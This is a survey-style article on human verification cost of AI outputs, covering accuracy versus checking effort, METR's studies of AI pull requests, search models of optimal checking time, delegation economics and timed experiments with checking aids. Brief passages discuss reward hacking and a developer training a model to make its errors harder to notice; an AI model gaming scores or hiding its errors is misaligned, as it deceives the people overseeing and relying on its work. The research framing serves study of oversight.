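# Human verification cost as a measure of AI systems

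## What verification cost measures

Verification cost is the human time and effort spent deciding whether to rely on an AI system's output, together with the errors that people miss. AI models now produce cited reports, long arguments, mathematical proofs and working software in minutes, and the person who asked for the work, or someone who uses it later, has to find out whether it is right. Engineers and psychologists studied similar checking work in control rooms and cockpits in the 1980s. AI researchers took up the subject again in the 2020s, partly because the usual way of grading AI models doesn't measure it.

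The usual grade for a model is accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly or of tasks on which its work passes an automatic test. Accuracy measures how often the model is wrong but doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right. Someone who must deliver 100 correct answers still has to check all of them, unless something in the output marks the doubtful ones.

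Such marks can matter more than a little extra accuracy. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four families of models on six document tasks that financial firms do daily, such as extracting the terms of a fund or reconciling a balance against a list of transactions. With plain instructions, the models got 96.2% of the scored items right. When the instructions also required a source passage and a confidence rating for each item, accuracy fell to 94.8%. Yet to keep the remaining errors within 1% of items, a reviewer would have had to inspect every item from the plain set-up but only 49% from the other, because the ratings let the reviewer start with the least certain items. The saving is uncertain, because errors exceeded the 1% limit in 3 of 20 configurations and Ahuja calculated the share of items to inspect without timing any reviewers.

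In software, too, work that scores well on a benchmark may not be usable. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests to grade each fix. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what enters a project) review 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The agents ran on models from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not respond to reviewers' comments, so the result is more useful for interpreting benchmark scores than for judging what today's agents can do.

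### The parts of the cost

Checking means finding the evidence, following the argument, deciding when to stop, and fixing what is wrong. The person who does this is the checker.

A checker finds the evidence by opening a cited source and looking for the passage, looking up a figure, or running a program. A reference shortens this search, but as Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out in *Managing Verification Debt*, a cited paper doesn't support a claim until someone has read the paper and found the evidence there.

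Following the argument can take little effort or a great deal, depending on what the output gives the checker to work with. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use the example of an AI that is asked whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit and answers "yes". With only that answer, a person must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also highlights the path, the person can trace it in time proportional to its length. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the person learns that the explanation is bad, but not whether another path exists. Most explanations that researchers have tested list the factors that weighed most in a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. This describes how the model reached its answer but gives people no way to check it. In the studies that Fok and Weld reviewed, explanations clearly helped a person and an AI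 together outperform either one alone only where the explanations let the person verify the answer.

The length of an output is also a poor predictor of how long it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material can be checked quickly. They also observe that a novice may need days to check a claim that an expert settles in minutes. Verification cost therefore depends on both the output and the person checking it, so a figure that omits who did the checking is hard to use.

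It is hard to know when to stop checking. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, notes in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are making is done. A checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what form it takes. Feigh compares the job to airport screening, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones. If the comparison holds, a more accurate model leaves fewer errors, but the checker is more likely to miss each one.

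After the first check, a person repairs the work and checks it again. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and its code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of the results closely and found none ready to merge. They estimated that the code that passed the tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of human work, on tasks that took the original developers 1.3 hours. That average is based on the staff's rough estimates for four pieces of code.

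The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people report it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The experimenters had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them. Workers who had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong flagged fewer figures and let more errors through than workers who only had to mark them.

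People also spend time specifying the task and waiting for the draft before they check anything. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of specifying a task from the effort of verifying and correcting the result. It points out that specification remains even where checking is automatic, because knowing whether an answer is right does not supply the right answer. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds the time spent waiting for the draft. Accuracy benchmarks measure none of this. Verification cost covers checking and repair, and only a trial that times a whole job measures the rest.

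### Two ways for a check to fail

A false acceptance is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and a false rejection is a correct output that the checker rejects. The false acceptance rate is a share of the wrong outputs, and the false rejection rate is a share of the correct ones. An escaped error is one still in the work at handover, after any checking and repair. How often errors escape depends on the model as well as the checker. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker accepts 40% of the wrong outputs, errors escape in 4% of tasks.

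False rejections attract less attention because nobody downstream sees them. METR's 2026 study measured something close to them. As a baseline, maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them, and accepted only 68%. Maintainers differ in taste, and they lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, so not all of the rejections were clear mistakes. Still, anyone who timed these reviews and assumed every rejection was correct would have attributed a good deal of reviewer inconsistency to the code's author.

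Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, pointed to signal detection theory as a way to separate a checker's skill from their strictness. The theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, describes a checker by how well they tell right solutions from wrong ones and how much evidence they want before accepting one. A checker who becomes stricter makes fewer false acceptances and more false rejections without getting any better at telling right from wrong solutions. One way to measure that ability is to plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in otherwise sound work, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends scoring such tests for false alarms as well as misses.

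A checker's overall accuracy can hide a drop in the share of errors they catch. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports on an experiment by researchers at Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI outputs. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, and 61.7% or 64.5% with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. But where the AI was wrong, the share of errors they caught fell from 36.7% alone to 20.6% with help. Better results where the AI was right offset this drop.

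Verification time is misleading without an error rate. Lijo imagines two analysts who get the same AI draft of a one-page brief, which takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. On what Lijo calls the stopwatch view, the second analyst has saved more time. On the ledger view, which follows the work until someone uses it, that analyst finished 28 minutes sooner by leaving two wrong figures for somebody else to find. A small real example comes from the experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which workers spent an average of 55 seconds per figure whether their verdict was right or wrong.

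### A worked example

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, whether they do it unaided from the start or after rejecting an AI output. Model A is wrong 5% of the time. Each of its outputs takes 30 minutes to check, and the checker misses 10% of the errors. Model B is wrong 10% of the time. Each of its outputs takes 6 minutes to check, and the checker misses 40% of the errors.

| | Model A | Model B |
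|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 5% | 10% |
| Checking time per task | 30 min | 6 min |
| Share of errors the checker misses | 10% | 40% |
| Tasks with an error the checker catches | 4.5% | 6% |
| Redo time, averaged over all tasks | 2.7 min | 3.6 min |
| Total human time per task | 32.7 min | 9.6 min |
| Escaped errors | 0.5% | 4% |

The redo time is the share of caught errors multiplied by 60 minutes, and the share of escaped errors is the share of wrong outputs multiplied by the share of those missed. Over a hundred tasks, A takes about 54 hours of human time and lets through an average of 0.5 errors, while B takes 16 hours and lets through four. A is more accurate and B takes less human time, so the better choice depends on how much an escaped error costs. Models of checking can calculate the cost at which the better choice changes.

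The example leaves out false rejections. If the checker also rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, A would take 38.4 minutes and B 15.0, and people would spend more time redoing good work than bad. The example also assumes that people working alone make no errors. If they got 2% of these tasks wrong, A would lower that error rate and B would double it. Lijo therefore compares the errors left in finished work with and without the tool, using independent auditors who do not know which work was done with it.

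### Who pays

The person who saves time with an AI and the person who checks its output are often different people. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, describes this problem for scientific papers. An author structures an argument once, but every reader who wants to verify it must find the claims again, match each to its evidence and recover assumptions that the author never wrote down. If an extra hour of the author's work saved thirty readers ten minutes each, readers would save five hours in total, but the author has little reason to do that work. Ma argues that AI makes the problem worse because the work of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter, and because an author who lets a model write the text may never have worked out the structure. This is a position paper that relies more on reasoning about costs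 than on measured times.

The same problem occurs in offices. *AI Debt* describes rework that falls on people other than the AI's user, and concludes that organisations should measure whole workflows as well as each user's time savings. The burden can also be uneven among users. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had encountered unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. These figures are self-reported and do not measure how long checking takes, but they suggest that people whom a model serves badly do more of the checking.

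Checking automated systems was difficult long before language models. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes chemical plants and flight decks where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed. People cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a source where little happens, and the skills they need for taking over fade while they watch. The operator must also judge a system that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer help lowered performance because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

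Two years later Woods described a computer adviser that offers solutions for a person to accept or reject. The person remains responsible for the outcome while the machine does the work, and may reject everything or accept everything, since the consequences of wrongly overriding the machine are too severe. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. He also objected to judging such a system by whether its solutions are usually correct, and wanted designers to judge the person and the machine together. The split between responsibility and work applies fully to someone reading an AI-written report, but the findings on vigilance apply only in part, because the reader can take a day over the report and a plant operator responding to an alarm cannot.

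### Verification cost as an evaluation target

An evaluation target is a measure that developers report when they release a model, that buyers and rivals use to compare models, and that developers may train models to improve. Accuracy on SWE-bench Verified became an evaluation target. For verification cost to become one, developers would have to publish, for specified tasks and kinds of checker, how many minutes a person spends checking and the errors they miss.

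Training a model towards a measure changes how useful the measure is. METR warned in a 2025 update that incrementally improving models against automatic scores may encourage reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the job, and may bring no matching gain in real work. Checking time on its own would be an especially bad target. Feigh notes that people tend to believe material that is easy to read, so a developer who trained a model only to shorten checking could succeed by making its errors harder to notice. In Lijo's example, that developer would be training for the second analyst. A target that combines checking time with escaped errors prevents this, as long as someone can find the errors that the checkers missed.

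Measuring verification cost is also more expensive than running automatic tests, which are fast and reusable, because it requires people, and new people or new tasks whenever the model changes.

### Four kinds of output

How much of the checking a machine can do depends on the kind of output. For cited text, the checker has to establish citation support, meaning whether the source backs the claim attached to it. A program can confirm that a quoted passage occurs in the source, as Ahuja's did, but a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. Written reasoning, such as a worked solution or an argument for a decision, often has no outside source to check against. Its verification cost then depends mostly on legibility, which is how easily a person can follow the steps and spot a wrong one.

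The effort needed to check a proof depends greatly on its form. An expert must follow a proof in ordinary mathematical prose line by line. A program can check every step of a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, but Celik and Al-Hashimi stress that a person must still decide whether the specification, the precise statement of what the proof establishes, matches the intended problem. Code lies somewhere between the two. Tests check much of its behaviour automatically, but METR's maintainers also rejected changes that had passed the tests, some because they broke other parts of the project or fell short of its standards, and some because they did not fix the problem.

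## Theoretical models of how much checking pays

### Is checking easier than producing?

Delegating a task to an AI saves time only if checking and repairing the output takes less time than doing the task. Many familiar tasks are far easier to check than to do, so people often assume that delegating saves time. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Engineers need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Wei also gives cases where checking takes as long as doing the task, or longer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether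 it benefits people would take years.

People can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to check an answer to a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests makes a short program almost as easy to check. A developer who can score answers automatically can also train a model on the scores. Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this, which holds that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. By this law, the easiest tasks to train on have a right answer that everyone accepts and a check that takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and can rank answers.

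Few human checks meet those conditions, so the law mostly concerns checks that programs do. If AI improves fastest where programs can check the work, the tasks on which models stay unreliable will tend to be the ones people have to check.

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, thinks it is wrong to assume that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. The assumption owes a lot to complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Theorists call a problem NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most of them believe that some NP problems are much harder to solve than to check. Wentworth replies that this only covers problems chosen for being easy to check: "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Outside that class, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write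 a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth expects that a close look at almost any household purchase, such as a keyboard or a desk chair, would reveal flaws that make the owner's life worse and that the owner would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't notice the flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. For example, a badly placed screen gives someone a sore neck hours later, and it takes some thought to connect the two. Wentworth cannot even write down a test for some other questions, such as which fridge is best for someone by their own long-term values. Nobody can state those criteria precisely, so they could not check a proof that a particular fridge was best. Wentworth worries that people who delegate research to AI will similarly get work that is good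 in the ways they know how to check and bad in other ways that matter.

Readers of the post objected that it shows only that checking can be hard. A buyer can still judge a chair's comfort more easily than build a chair, and one reader saw no reason to care about hidden flaws in a fridge unless building a better fridge would be easier than finding them. Similarly, in the halting example, a person who receives a baffling program can ask for a simpler one. That helps when an output is visibly hard to check, but not when a chair seems fine and has a hidden flaw.

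Wei's Instagram example fits both Wei's view and Wentworth's. A layperson can see that the site loads and accepts photos, but not that it leaks passwords. Wei leaves out the properties that nobody thinks to test, and Wentworth leaves out the harm of missing them, which is sometimes small enough to accept. Wentworth replies that safety is different because one property that is both essential and hard to verify is enough to make delegation dangerous.

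Experiments on AI models give modest support to the view that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on checking their own solutions to open-ended problems in frontier mathematics. Human annotators had marked each step of these solutions, and the models agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than they had got right. The comparison favours checking, though, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators as often as its steps were correct. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that an AI checker's success also depends on how hard the problem is and how capable the model that wrote the solution is, so the ratio of checking effort to solving effort is not fixed.

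Checking also requires a standard. According to *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), verification takes little effort only once a specification exists, and models that are better at judging answers are not correspondingly better at writing the specification. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check answers can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one, so producing is harder than checking only because of the search. But when no exact standard exists, the check is an approximate judgment of quality, and picking the best candidate raises the expected quality without guaranteeing a good answer.

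*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Picking the candidate the judge scored highest out of 4,096 achieved half the gain of a perfect check. The paper also argues that checks which are accurate, use few resources and are hard to fool exist today only in formal domains, such as proof checking, running programs and the rules of games. Human raters and AI judges both fail once a model is trained hard enough against them.

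How long a person should spend checking an output depends on more than how hard it is to check compared with producing it. Even a check that is much easier than producing the output may not be worth doing if errors are rare and easy to fix later, while one that is nearly as hard can still be essential.

### How long to check

Lijo's paper has the most explicit model of this choice. It adapts the theory of search that Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s, replacing the vessel at sea with an error in a draft. The model uses five quantities.

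| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the draft contains an error | 10% |
| V | Minutes the person spends checking | To be chosen |
| κ | Average minutes needed to find an error, if there is one | 5 |
| R | Minutes needed to repair an error once found | 10 |
| c | Minutes that an escaped error costs later, whoever pays | 600 |

The chance of finding an error within V minutes, if there is one, is

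s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ).

This formula assumes that the checker's chance of finding any given remaining error stays the same from minute to minute. With κ = 5, the checker finds 63% of errors in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15, with fewer found in each minute than in the one before.

The expected loss from a draft, in minutes, is the sum of the time spent checking it, the time spent repairing errors the checker finds, and the later losses from errors the checker misses.

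J(V) = V + q·s(V)·R + q·(1 − s(V))·c

The time spent writing the request and waiting for the draft would add a constant, which does not affect the choice of V. One more minute of checking adds 1 to the first part. In return it finds an extra q·(1/κ)·e^(−V/κ) errors on average, and each of them costs R minutes instead of c. The checker should therefore continue until the saving has fallen to one minute:

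(q(c − R)/κ)·e^(−V/κ) = 1

Solving for V gives the best checking time, V* = κ ln(q(c − R)/κ). Lijo simplifies this by defining a threshold error rate, q† = κ/(c − R), so that

V* = κ ln(q/q†).

If q is at or below q†, even the first minute saves less than a minute, and the best checking time is zero.

In the example, q† = 5/590, or about 0.85%. A draft with a 10% chance of an error is almost 12 times above the threshold, and 5 × ln(11.8) is about 12 minutes. After that long, the checker has missed a share q†/q of the errors. Multiplying by q gives the share of all drafts in which an error escapes, which is simply q†. The same values of κ, R and c give these results for other models:

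| Chance of an error in the draft | Best checking time | Errors found | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 min | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 0% | 0.5% |

### Better models, cheaper checking and misplaced trust

The last column shows the model's most surprising result. As long as checking is worthwhile, a better AI makes the work faster but leaves just as many errors in the finished product, because a sensible checker checks a more reliable draft less. Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so a tenfold fall in errors saves κ ln 10 minutes, about 11.5 in the example, whether accuracy rises from 70% to 97% or from 90% to 99%. On a leaderboard, the first gain would look three times as large, at 27 percentage points against 9.

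Faster checking can reduce the number of errors that escape even when a lower error rate would not. Suppose a developer halves κ to 2.5 minutes, perhaps by linking every figure in a draft to its source. For a model with a 10% error rate, the best checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and escaped errors fall by half, to 0.42%. If the developer instead halves the error rate to 5%, the best checking time falls to 8.9 minutes, but just as many errors escape as before. For models near the threshold, faster checking can increase the best checking time. At a 1% error rate, halving κ raises it from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because checking was barely worthwhile before. Higher stakes also reduce escaped errors, since a larger c lowers q†, but they require more checking.

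The formula assumes that the checker knows q. Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time but the checker believes the figure is 3%. The checker spends 6.3 minutes instead of 17.8, and errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. This saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the extra escaped errors lose about 46, for a net loss of about 34. In general, someone who believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, but still checks, loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. Overestimating the error rate wastes less time. A checker who thinks the model is ten times worse than it is loses about 7 minutes per draft.

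Measuring a model's true error rate also takes checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below the 0.85% threshold, someone has to audit 352 of the model's drafts on that kind of task and find no errors. For a threshold of q†, the audit needs about 3/q† drafts, so the tasks where escaped errors cost most need the largest audits before anyone can safely stop checking.

### The speed ceiling and the break-even price of an error

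A person using a model has to specify the task, wait for the draft and check it, however accurate the model is. If a task takes H minutes unaided, and these steps take P, L and V minutes, the speedup cannot exceed H/(P + L + V). Lijo compares this to Amdahl's law, under which the part of a computation that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors help. For GPT-5 on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, the maximum speedup is 3.6 times if an expert reviews every output.

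The ceiling depends on how long people spend checking, and under the model above they should check less as drafts improve. The ceiling therefore limits speedup most where an institution requires a full review whatever the error rate. In the example of a 60-minute task where Model A's output takes 30 minutes to check and Model B's takes 6, checking time alone limits the speedup to 2 for Model A and 10 for Model B, even if neither model ever made a mistake.

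The choice between A and B depends on how much harm an escaped error does, measured in human time. Lijo calculates the break-even cost, at which the two models are equally good, rather than assuming a single value, because a wrong figure in a board memo does more harm than a wrong colour on a slide. The break-even cost is the time saved per task divided by the extra escaped errors per task. Model B saves 23.1 minutes of human time per task compared with A, and its rate of escaped errors is 3.5 percentage points higher, so the break-even cost is 23.1 / 0.035 = 660 minutes, or 11 hours. B is the better choice if an escaped error does less harm than losing 11 hours of somebody's time, and A is better if it does more. If checkers also reject a tenth of the correct outputs, the break-even cost rises only slightly, to about 669 minutes.

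The break-even cost depends only on times and error rates, so it holds even if Lijo's model of checking does not. Health economists use the same calculation to compare treatments, with money in place of minutes. There is no break-even cost when one option is both faster and more accurate, because that option is better however much time an error loses. If people working alone got 2% of these tasks wrong, A would be faster and more accurate than they are. B would save 50.4 minutes per task but raise the error rate by 2 percentage points, so it would save time overall as long as each error lost less than 42 hours.

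These prices assume fixed checking times. Checking finds 90% of A's errors in 30 minutes and 60% of B's in 6 minutes. If the search formula holds for both models, κ is therefore 13 minutes for A and 6.5 for B. At the break-even price of 660 minutes, the best checking times would be about 11 minutes for A and 15 for B. The total cost per task, including later costs, would fall from 36 minutes to about 27 for both models. Errors would then escape in 2.2% of A's tasks and 1.1% of B's. A's rate would be higher, even though A is the more accurate model, because its errors are harder to find.

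### A test on AI checkers

Lijo tested parts of the model on AI checkers, because an experimenter can set the error rate, tell the checker what it is and count every step the checker takes. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, and Lijo put one wrong figure in some of them, such as a figure from the wrong period or another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the drafts with a tool that showed one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every figure. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was worth doing whenever the error rate was above 4.5%.

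Lijo gave the checker a fixed number of lookups on drafts with a seeded error. The checker caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This matches the diminishing returns the model assumes, but with 25 drafts for each number of lookups, the data only slightly favoured the exponential curve over a straight line.

Next, Lijo told the checker the drafter's true error rate and let it choose how much to check. On average it checked more as the error rate rose, as the model predicts. But 96% of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. It looked up nothing in three in four reviews at a 2% error rate, everything in about half at 5%, and everything in all of them at 10% and above. The checker apparently compared only a full check with no check, although a partial check was sometimes better. At a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have saved about four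 minutes per draft compared with either extreme.

In the test of misplaced trust, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave the checker the true rate, it checked all 40 drafts and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo said the rate was 3%, the checker made no lookups on 29 of the 40 drafts, and a wrong figure reached the final brief in 22.5% of cases. Under the time values in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes per draft to escaped errors. All of the harm came from making fewer lookups, since the checker corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the checker described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

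This supports the claim that too much trust makes work faster and worse, at least for one AI model whose prompt spelled out the costs. It doesn't support the finer prediction that checking time rises smoothly with the error rate. The test also could not show escaped errors holding steady above zero, because the checker could find everything in nine lookups. A person checking a long report or a large program may never find everything. The seeded errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones, but Lijo could not compare the two because the drafter made no errors of its own in 140 briefs.

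Lijo did not test any people, and nobody has yet tested the model's two most useful predictions on human checkers. The model predicts that a better AI leaves checkers with the same rate of escaped errors, and that easier checking lowers both errors and total time.

### Which assumptions carry the results

The logarithm and the constant rate of escaped errors both depend on the exponential search formula. When Lijo replaced it with curves on which errors get easier or harder to find over time, neither result held. The result about misplaced trust did hold in all 12 comparisons with other curves. The checker who trusted too much was never slower and never let fewer errors through, and a proof extends this result to any curve.

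The model also assumes that the checker reads for the planned time even after finding an error. If the checker stops at the first error, errors escape in 0.84% of drafts when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and in 0.60% when it is wrong 30% of the time, so slightly more errors escape with the better AI. The model's other simplifications are that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work and that checkers never reject anything correct. If, as Feigh argues, checkers miss rare errors more often than common ones, the model would fail in another way, because κ would grow as the AI improved.

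The assumption most likely to fail in an office is that the checker weighs the full cost of an escaped error. Suppose the checker bears only a tenth of the 600 minutes and a colleague or client bears the rest. Then c is 60 for the checker, and q† rises from 0.85% to 10%. At that threshold, the checker does not check a model that is wrong one time in ten, even with an accurate estimate of its reliability.

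*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker maximises their own payoff, but the employer has different gains and losses from the same outcome. The chance of catching an error can follow the same exponential curve as in Lijo's model, with a parameter for the worker's skill at this.

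In the model's illustrative setting, the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the success rate, and a worker who delegates everything has to catch at least 38% of the AI's errors to get back to 75%. Workers who are good at catching errors produce better work with AI than without it. Workers who are bad at it may still delegate because it saves them effort, and the employer gets worse work. A better AI can also lower the quality of some workers' output, if they start delegating work they would previously have done themselves.

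The changes in behaviour are abrupt. For any given level of checking, the worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating either all of them or none, and a tiny difference in ability can move a worker from one to the other. If real workers behave this way, an employer might see no warning before the checking stops. The paper shows that the abruptness depends on the payoff being linear in the share delegated, not on the particular detection curve. Diminishing returns to delegation, or a worker's preference for variety, would make the changes more gradual.

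### Longer outputs

Lijo's model describes a draft of fixed length, but AI can lengthen a draft with almost no effort. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model what passing a partial check implies about a long document. A document contains n claims, of which f are false if the document is unreliable. A checker examines b claims at random and passes the document if all of them hold up. For long documents, the chance that an unreliable one passes is roughly e^(−bf/n). This is Lijo's search formula, except that the average time to find an error grows in proportion to the length of the document.

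If half of a set of documents are reliable and each of the others contains two false claims, a document that passes a check of five claims has an 82% chance of being reliable if it contains 10 claims, but only a 53% chance if it contains 80. Without checking, the chance is 50%. Adding true claims to an unreliable document makes it more likely to pass and makes a pass less informative. For a pass to mean at least an 80% chance of reliability, the checker must examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

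Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on documents they assembled from claims labelled true or false in public fact-checking datasets. This tests the arithmetic but not real checkers, who would also make mistakes. The result is strongest when errors are sparse. When one in five claims was false at every document length, the chance that a document that passed five checks was reliable fell only from 82% to 76% as documents got longer. Long, mostly correct documents are therefore the hardest to certify, and better models produce more of them.

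*The Novelty Bottleneck* extends the proportionality to all human effort. It treats a task as a series of E decisions, of which a share ν is novel, meaning that the AI cannot predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those, and also has to check outputs, correct errors and break the task into pieces. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, total human effort is

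H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the three c terms are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. Making outputs easier to verify lowers the number in brackets and leaves H proportional to E. With 30% of decisions novel, the paper's formula gives 0.37 units of human effort per decision when programs can check nothing, and 0.08 when they can check everything. That is a large saving, but a task twice as long still needs twice the effort in either case.

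The proportionality is more an assumption than a discovery, and the paper calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping". It also lists ways the assumption could fail. One high-level instruction might settle many later decisions. Formal proofs and automatic tests can make the human effort of verification independent of the task's length, and that effort is already fixed for tasks with a fully stated goal that a machine can check. An AI that learned during the task what the person wanted would need less and less direction, so specification might grow only with the logarithm of E. The paper considers this last possibility the most likely to overturn its conclusion. The claim about verifiability therefore holds for tasks that keep requiring novel decisions at a steady rate, but how many long tasks do so is an open question.

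### Checking across an economy

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask what happens when checking becomes the scarce input for a whole economy. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two costs. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S,

where w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A firm will automate a task when the first cost is below the human wage, and can afford to verify it when the second is below the budget for checking. Together the two conditions sort tasks into four groups.

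| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

As computing power grows, more tasks become cheap to automate. Verification doesn't get cheaper in the same way, because it depends on human experience, which accumulates slowly and may shrink if AI takes over the routine work on which junior staff learn. In the limit, every task is cheap to automate, and the share of AI work that a firm can rely on equals the share that people can afford to verify. Firms deploy the rest anyway if their competitors do. The authors argue that having AI check AI mostly hides the problem, rather than reducing it, where both systems have the same blind spots.

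The model explains why AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the output in seconds. But it defines the cost to verify unusually, so that an expert who learns after a year whether a decision was right bears 365 times the cost of one who learns after a day, even if both spent ten minutes on the check. Catalini and colleagues justify this by noting that the expert is answerable for an undetected error during the wait. That is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it doesn't measure checking time. They also count any check that becomes automatic, such as a unit test, as part of execution. This makes verification human by definition, so its scarcity is less of a finding. They do allow for better monitoring, which reveals errors sooner, and for training that builds experience faster, and either would move tasks back to the left. The model leaves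 open the empirical question of how quickly that could happen.

Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, develops a more specific version for scientific peer review. Journal editors can't see how good a researcher's work is, but they can use a paper's scope as a clue because weak researchers find ambitious projects hard to imitate. When AI makes research easier to produce, imitation gets easier too, so editors have to demand broader papers to tell strong researchers from weak ones, and these take reviewers longer to check. Eventually no feasible amount of reviewer time can separate the two groups, and editors direct more attention to weaker work. Reviewers volunteer according to how much their time contributes to science, so they then offer less of it.

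Beyond some level of technology, both reviewer time and the amount of verified knowledge stop rising and may fall, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same fall in production costs would never reduce either. Achim finds that better tools for checking, more informative screening before review and submission fees that depend on scope can all ease the problem. In a version with two types of researcher, such fees remove it once production costs are low enough.

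## Timed experiments on checking cited text and written reasoning

Lijo's model predicts that making an output quicker to check saves time and lets fewer errors through. This makes sense if people find errors sooner, but they also finish sooner when something persuades them to stop looking. Since 2023 several research groups have given people AI outputs with and without a checking aid, such as links to data, an explanation, or a diagram of the argument. Most timed the checking and counted the mistakes. Some aids saved time and left accuracy unchanged, two made people check faster but miss more errors, and one kind helped people find errors without clearly saving time.

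### Links from text to data

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) ran one of the early tests in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*. Their method, SymGen, has a language model summarise a table of data, with placeholders for the figures. To report that a basketball player scored 30 points, for example, the model writes the name of the field that holds the player's points, and a program fills in the value. When a reader hovers over the number, the interface shows which field it came from and highlights that cell in the table.

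Three of the researchers judged the links in 20 summaries of basketball games and found that over 99% pointed to the right field. A simple program that searched the text for values from the table got only 35% to 46% right, because each game had over 600 fields and many held the same number.

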